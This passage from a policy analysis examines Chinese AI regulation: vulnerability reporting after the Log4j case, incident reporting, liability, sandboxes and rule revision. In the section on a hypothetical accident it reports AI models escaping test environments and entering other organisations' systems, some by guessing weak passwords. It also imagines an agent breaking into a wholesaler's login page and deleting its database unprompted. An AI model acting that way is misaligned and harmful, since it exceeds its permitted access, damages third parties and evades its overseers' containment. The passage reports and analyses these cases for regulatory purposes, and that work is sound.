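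The flaw became public on 9 December, and MIIT said it learned of the flaw that day from other specialists. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats, but did not fine it. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

Alibaba Cloud was allowed to report the Log4j flaw to Apache first, because Apache makes Log4j. MIIT objected that the company had not also told the ministry. Whether the two-day deadline applied is debatable. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and the rules only encourage finders to report flaws in other people's software. But many companies, including cloud providers, had built Log4j into their own products, which would make them responsible for reporting the flaw.

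MIIT had a reasonable case for wanting early notice, since Chinese banks and hospitals also used the software and the government could prepare them for an emergency update. But a report within two days would have reached MIIT by 26 November, about two weeks before most users could protect themselves. In its 2022 review of the case, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board warned that the Chinese rules could give Beijing time to exploit flaws before anyone had fixed them. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that flaws sent to MIIT also reached a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

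Other governments also require early reports, but usually about a narrower set of flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule covers flaws that may be unknown outside the company, which makes the reports more useful to the state for both defence and attack.

### Flaws in AI models

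A lifecycle rule would have to define a flaw in an AI model. The 2021 rules would fit well if the software DeepSeek publishes for running its models had a bug that let strangers into a server. It is less clear whether they cover a jailbreak, which exploits what the model has learned rather than a mistake in the code. Developers constantly find new jailbreaks and often cannot fix them without training the model further. If Moonshot had to report each one to MIIT within two days, it could send more reports than officials could read.

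MIIT is already preparing for such flaws. In August 2026 its vice minister Xin Guobin promised to monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and make good use of a database of flaws in AI products, as CCTV's website (央视网) reported in *筑牢技术底座* (2026). If the lifecycle rules require reporting of "vulnerabilities", this database is an obvious place to send the reports.

The ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws could do more harm in AI than in ordinary software, because one jailbreak may work on models from many developers. An Alibaba researcher who found such a jailbreak could tell each affected developer, but could not give the unpublished details to a foreign safety institute that wanted to test other models for the same weakness.

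This is hard to reconcile with Wang's call for countries to notify one another of vulnerabilities, which also covered risk warnings and emergency responses, according to Caiwen. The US and Chinese presidents had already agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Phoenix reported. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 38 countries have joined as founding members, according to Xinhua in *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (2026). Governments could exchange warnings through the channel or the organisation, but companies would need an exception to the 2021 rules to exchange them directly.

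### A hypothetical accident with an open model

AI systems have already broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, as China News Service (中国新闻网) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, using methods such as guessing weak passwords, according to Phoenix. These incidents all happened during testing, so a reporting rule limited to public services would not cover them.

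In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an agent built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2 model to collect prices. The agent reaches a Guangdong wholesaler's login page, guesses the password and accidentally deletes the order database. Nobody told it to break in. The wholesaler loses 6 million yuan.

The loss is above 5 million yuan, so the wholesaler must report the incident to Guangdong's CAC office within four hours. But the wholesaler knows only that an intruder deleted its data. Only the people running the agent could explain what happened, and their duties are much less clear.

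| Who runs the agent | Who clearly has to report | Who else may know what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, as a public service | The wholesaler | Moonshot |
| A Chinese company on machines rented from Alibaba Cloud | The wholesaler | That company, and Alibaba Cloud to a limited extent |
| A company in Singapore on its own machines | The wholesaler | The Singapore company |

If Moonshot runs the service, the accident has not damaged its own network. The incident measures mainly address operators whose own systems or services are affected, though the CAC could argue that they also cover harm an operator causes to someone else. The duty to report illegal use would not apply, because the retailer did not order the break-in. If Moonshot traced the accident to a bug in the agent's permission controls, it would probably have to tell MIIT within two days. A model's tendency to guess passwords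 is harder to classify as a product flaw.

If an Alibaba Cloud customer has downloaded the weights, that customer is the operator instead of Moonshot. Alibaba Cloud can see that a rented machine is sending unusual traffic, but normally not what the agent was asked to do. Under the incident measures, operators must require their technical contractors, by contract, to warn them of incidents. Alibaba Cloud may therefore have to warn its customer, but it has no clear duty to tell the CAC unless its own systems are affected. Moonshot might never hear about the accident. If the customer instead paid for access to Qwen through Alibaba's API, Alibaba would also be the model's provider and would have records of the agent's requests.

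Chinese rules largely do not apply to the Singapore company if it offers no service in China. If the wholesaler were also abroad, no Chinese rule would clearly require anyone to report the accident, even though the model came from Beijing.

### Who would pay for the damage

Courts would decide who pays damages, which is a separate question from who must report the incident. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that responsibility depends on who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the harm. If Moonshot runs the agent, all three point to Moonshot. In the Alibaba Cloud case, the customer has control and probably most of the profit. Alibaba earns rent but has little control, and Moonshot could perhaps have foreseen that its model would guess passwords.

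Pan Jingui (潘金贵), a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, would go further in holding developers responsible. Pan argues in the same article that developers shape what a model produces by choosing its training data, designing it and filtering its output, so they cannot claim to be neutral suppliers of technology. The argument is strongest for a chatbot the developer runs itself, because a deployer who downloaded the weights may have retrained the model and replaced the filters.

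The Hangzhou Internet Court has held that generative AI is a service, not a product, according to Legal 500. A manufacturer in China can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but the court held that an AI service provider is liable for a wrong answer only if it was at fault. The court said providers should take reasonable steps to improve accuracy, correct errors and explain the system's limits. Published weights look more like a product than a chatbot does, because the developer hands them over and provides no continuing service. A court could still treat them differently from ordinary goods, especially if the developer gave them away.

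### What a lifecycle rule could change

The most useful new duty would require whoever runs an agent to report serious damage it caused to others, even if the operator's own network was unharmed, and to tell the model's developer. If the agent used one of Moonshot's open models, telling Moonshot would let it warn other users and correct the next version. Alibaba Cloud could have a narrower duty to preserve records and pass on a warning when it detected an attack from a rented machine. Making it inspect everything its customers' agents do would be far more intrusive and would let Alibaba see its competitors' business.

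China could not easily impose the same duty on the Singapore company. It could require Moonshot to keep a public contact address for reporting accidents and to tell the authorities about serious ones it learns of from abroad. But this could recreate the conflict from the Log4j case. If the Singapore company knew that everything it told Moonshot would reach MIIT within two days, it might say nothing. A better rule would require a short early warning about the type and scale of the danger, and let the developer withhold details an attacker could use until a fix was ready.

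## Transition periods, sandboxes and periodic revision

More tests and reports would take developers time and money. Wang offered three ways to limit the burden: transition periods with guidance, regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, and regular reviews so that the government can revise outdated provisions. He did not say how long a transition would last or how often the reviews would happen. Chinese practice since 2023 gives some idea of what to expect, although the largest concessions to AI companies so far came while a rule was still a draft.

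### How long companies would have

A departmental rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The CAC published the Interim Measures on 13 July 2023 and brought them into force 33 days later, on 15 August. Companies later had five and a half months to prepare for the labelling rules and about six for GB/T 45654-2025, the main safety standard for generative AI.

Whether six months is enough depends on the duty. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so six months is roughly one generation of its models. In that time it could add a jailbreak test or set up a system for reporting accidents. A limit on dangerous biology texts in training data would be harder to meet, because Moonshot would need to know about it before assembling the data. If training had already begun, Moonshot might have to restart it.

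Wang also did not say what would happen to models already in use. The European Union's AI Act gave developers two more years to comply for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. Chinese law does not usually apply new rules retroactively, so weights that DeepSeek published before the rules took effect would probably remain lawful. A long transition could therefore encourage developers to publish powerful models early, which is a reason to require tests for dangerous abilities sooner than other duties.

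A transition period is of little use to a company that cannot tell what a rule covers. When the rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance closed the features in Qwen and Doubao that let users build their own agents. Tencent had removed a similar feature two weeks earlier. Xue Jun (薛军), a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of complying and uncertainty about the risks. The rules apply to "continuing emotional interaction", and people disagree about what counts as emotional.

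Commercial motives may have played a part, since Doubao was shifting towards paid office tools. Still, Alibaba closed the feature even though it can afford plenty of lawyers. Guidance with worked examples might have helped it more than a few extra months to comply.

### What a sandbox can relax

The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* explains that AI regulatory sandboxes relax rules by waiving specific legal provisions or compliance procedures. In China, the possible waivers depend on who made the rule. The CAC could relax its own filing procedure for a trial, but only the national legislature or its Standing Committee can suspend part of a statute, and only for a set purpose, area and period. A city sandbox therefore could not let Alibaba train Qwen on shoppers' personal records without the legal grounds that the Personal Information Protection Law requires.

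Some cities already run AI sandboxes, on very different terms. The state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) compared two of them in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026):

| | Guangzhou | Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | One-person companies, automatically | Applicants that pass checks on their credit record and the safety and stability of their technology |
| What they must submit | No application | A plan for the trial |
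| Supervision | Usually one year, with no fine for a first violation and few on-site inspections | Monitoring from start to finish |

Guangzhou's officials inspect a company on site only after a complaint, during a special campaign or to follow up a lead. This resembles the "trigger-based supervision" that the five-year plan mentions alongside sandboxes, according to Phoenix.

A model that passes a trial in one place may have to enter another sandbox in a different province. Economic Daily calls for national rules on sandbox entry, operation and exit, and for nationwide recognition of trial results. The commentary reports no results from either sandbox. Another of the paper's commentaries, *合力共筑人工智能安全屏障*, credits Chinese sandboxes with positive results but gives no figures. It recommends stricter conditions where a trial could threaten data or financial security.

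China has a better record with self-driving cars. In November 2023 MIIT and three other ministries opened a national pilot for cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions. Each carmaker had to apply jointly with the company that would operate the vehicles, and needed the host city's support. The ministries selected nine groups in June 2024. Each car then had to pass product tests and a safety assessment before it could use approved roads.

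MIIT approved the first two car models in December 2025, 25 months after the pilot began. One, from Changan, could drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The other, from Arcfox, could drive itself on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80. The Star reported that regulators had slowed approvals after three students died in a March 2025 crash in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode. Xiaomi was not one of the nine carmakers in the pilot, so an accident outside a sandbox can delay the companies inside it.

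A similar pilot would suit an AI agent that helps doctors in a few hospitals, because officials could limit the number of patients and stop the trial, but not the publication of open weights, because nobody can restrict who uses them or withdraw them afterward. Alibaba could easily assign staff to a long application of this kind. Guangzhou's terms help the smallest firms, including some that build products on DeepSeek's or Kimi's models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot are too large for automatic entry.

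Research on sandboxes gives little reason to expect wider benefits. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed a decade of them, beginning with British financial technology. The available evidence suggested that sandboxes help participating companies, but it did not show whether the resulting products benefit anyone else or how sandboxes affect regulation as a whole. According to Luo and Hong's *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, Chinese research has also concentrated on finance. Lü, Chen and colleagues (吕悦, 陈旭, 2026) compared nine countries in *静态到敏捷* and found that the design of AI sandboxes was still experimental and that countries differed on the sandboxes' legal basis and limits.

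### How the Interim Measures changed before they took effect

The CAC published the draft of the Interim Measures alone in April 2023. Three months later it issued the final text with six other agencies, including the NDRC. Kawashima (川島富士雄, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change as a sharp turn from control towards innovation. Besides dropping research and development from their scope, officials softened several duties:

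| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited answers | The provider must prevent a repeat within three months, through retraining or similar means | The provider must stop them promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline for the correction |
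| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | None of its own |

The Carnegie Endowment calls the draft's standard for data and answers effectively impossible to meet. No developer can check every statement in trillions of tokens, and a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. A company can take and document "effective measures". But the final text was stricter in one respect, because it added the duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

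The Star's article says the draft's rule on training data would have set Chinese developers back by months, and that the final text applied information controls only to output the public could see. This overstates the retreat, because providers still had to use lawful sources and, under the later standard, sample their training data for bad content. Officials replaced an impossible guarantee with a numerical limit that companies can at least test against.

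### How much companies influenced the changes

Baidu quietly lobbied for a softer text, according to the Carnegie Endowment, while Chinese scholars held discussions and published proposals. The final version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. According to The Star, Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda who has represented Alibaba, said that some influential technology companies had changed policies at the draft stage. The article does not link her remark to a particular provision or say that Alibaba was one of those companies.

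Lobbying was probably not the only cause, since officials had their own reasons to help the industry. Youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had convinced them that China was falling behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, were too new to have much influence. DeepSeek has since joined Alibaba in drafting standards. Moonshot did not help draft GB/T 45654-2025, so it may depend more on public consultations.

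### From the 2024 technical document to the 2025 standard

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, followed its February 2024 technical document with a draft national standard that May. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025. The main tests stayed almost the same, including the number of risks and the limits on bad training data and bad answers, so a company that had already filed a chatbot could reuse most of its work. The standard also added provisions for models that run on phones and other devices.

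The 2024 document cautioned providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about people who might use AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for these dangers. The 2025 standard refined the measurement of risks that regulators already tested for, but it did not add tests for these dangers either. Regular reviews of the lifecycle rules could have the same weakness if nobody is responsible for proposing new tests.

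### Who would review the rules

Wang assigned the reviews to the "relevant departments", according to Phoenix. He set no interval and no test for deciding that a provision is out of date. Existing law provides a partial answer:

- For standards, the bodies that issue them must collect feedback and review them, normally at least every five years. They must revise or withdraw those that no longer fit.
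- For departmental rules, ministries must promptly amend or repeal those that no longer fit. They may carry out a formal evaluation first, but the law sets no fixed interval.
- For statutes, the legislature's committees may evaluate how a law is working and must report the results to the Standing Committee.

Five years between reviews is far too long for AI. ChatGPT did not exist five years before Wang spoke. Annual reviews would be more useful for tests of model abilities, while other rules, such as those on handling complaints, could change less often.

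The choice of reviewer could matter as much as the interval between reviews. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC has promoted evaluations of how new regulations affect the economy, particularly business confidence. If it led the review, it might ask whether the filing procedure delays new products. The CAC might ask whether the procedure keeps prohibited content off the internet, and could easily approve a procedure that the NDRC would fault for delays.

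After Shenzhen's legislature inspected how the city's AI law was working, the city government adopted the legislature's suggestions on putting AI applications into use, according to Liaowang. The inspection changed the city's policies, but Liaowang does not mention any change to the law itself.

### Costs for large and small developers

Some compliance work takes about as long for a small company as for a large one. To meet GB/T 45654-2025, people must read at least 4,000 items of training text and 1,000 of the model's answers. At two minutes each, that is about 167 hours, or four weeks' work for one person, not counting the time to write the question banks and the report. This would barely affect Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had only a few hundred employees each in 2025, can also manage it, but they have fewer people to spare when a rule changes just before a release.

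Zhipu, another developer of large models, warned investors before its stock market listing in January 2026 that complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules was a substantial burden, and that regulators might not always find it compliant. Companies disclose almost every conceivable risk before listing, so the warning does not show how much Zhipu actually spends on compliance. Scholars told Caixin that Zhejiang University's draft AI law also responds to complaints about the burden on small and medium-sized firms.

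Transition periods would help smaller developers most if they have to build a compliance system from scratch. The benefits of periodic revision are more mixed. Alibaba has more products to recheck after each change, but it can follow several consultations at once and send experts to drafting committees. A start-up may not learn of a new requirement until its provincial CAC office returns its application.

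### Whether frequent revision helps

The argument for revising the rules periodically is that AI changes quickly. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) favours "moving fast in small steps", noting that the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible. Zhi Zhenfeng likewise told Legal Daily that China legislates first where the need is urgent and improves the rules as it goes. Revision matters for Moonshot because TC260 wrote the 2024 technical document with chatbots in mind, almost two years before Kimi could direct a hundred sub-agents. A test of written answers reveals little about what those agents will do.

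The main objection to periodic revision is that companies cannot plan around rules that keep changing, and that a vague power to revise gives regulators wide discretion. Revision could also make the rules stricter. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders relax control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. They made the concessions of 2023 when they felt behind. Chinese open models now have more downloads than American ones, so the next round of changes could be less generous, although a weak economy would give officials a reason for restraint.

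Leaving an unclear rule unchanged also hurts companies. The definition of emotional interaction that worried Alibaba needs clarifying, and a prompt revision could do that. The departments' discretion would be easier to accept if they published a timetable and their reasons for each change, consulted on the new text, and gave companies a new transition period whenever they added a duty. Wang's promises of predictable enforcement and reasonable transition periods are consistent with this approach, but he did not say whether they would apply to later revisions.
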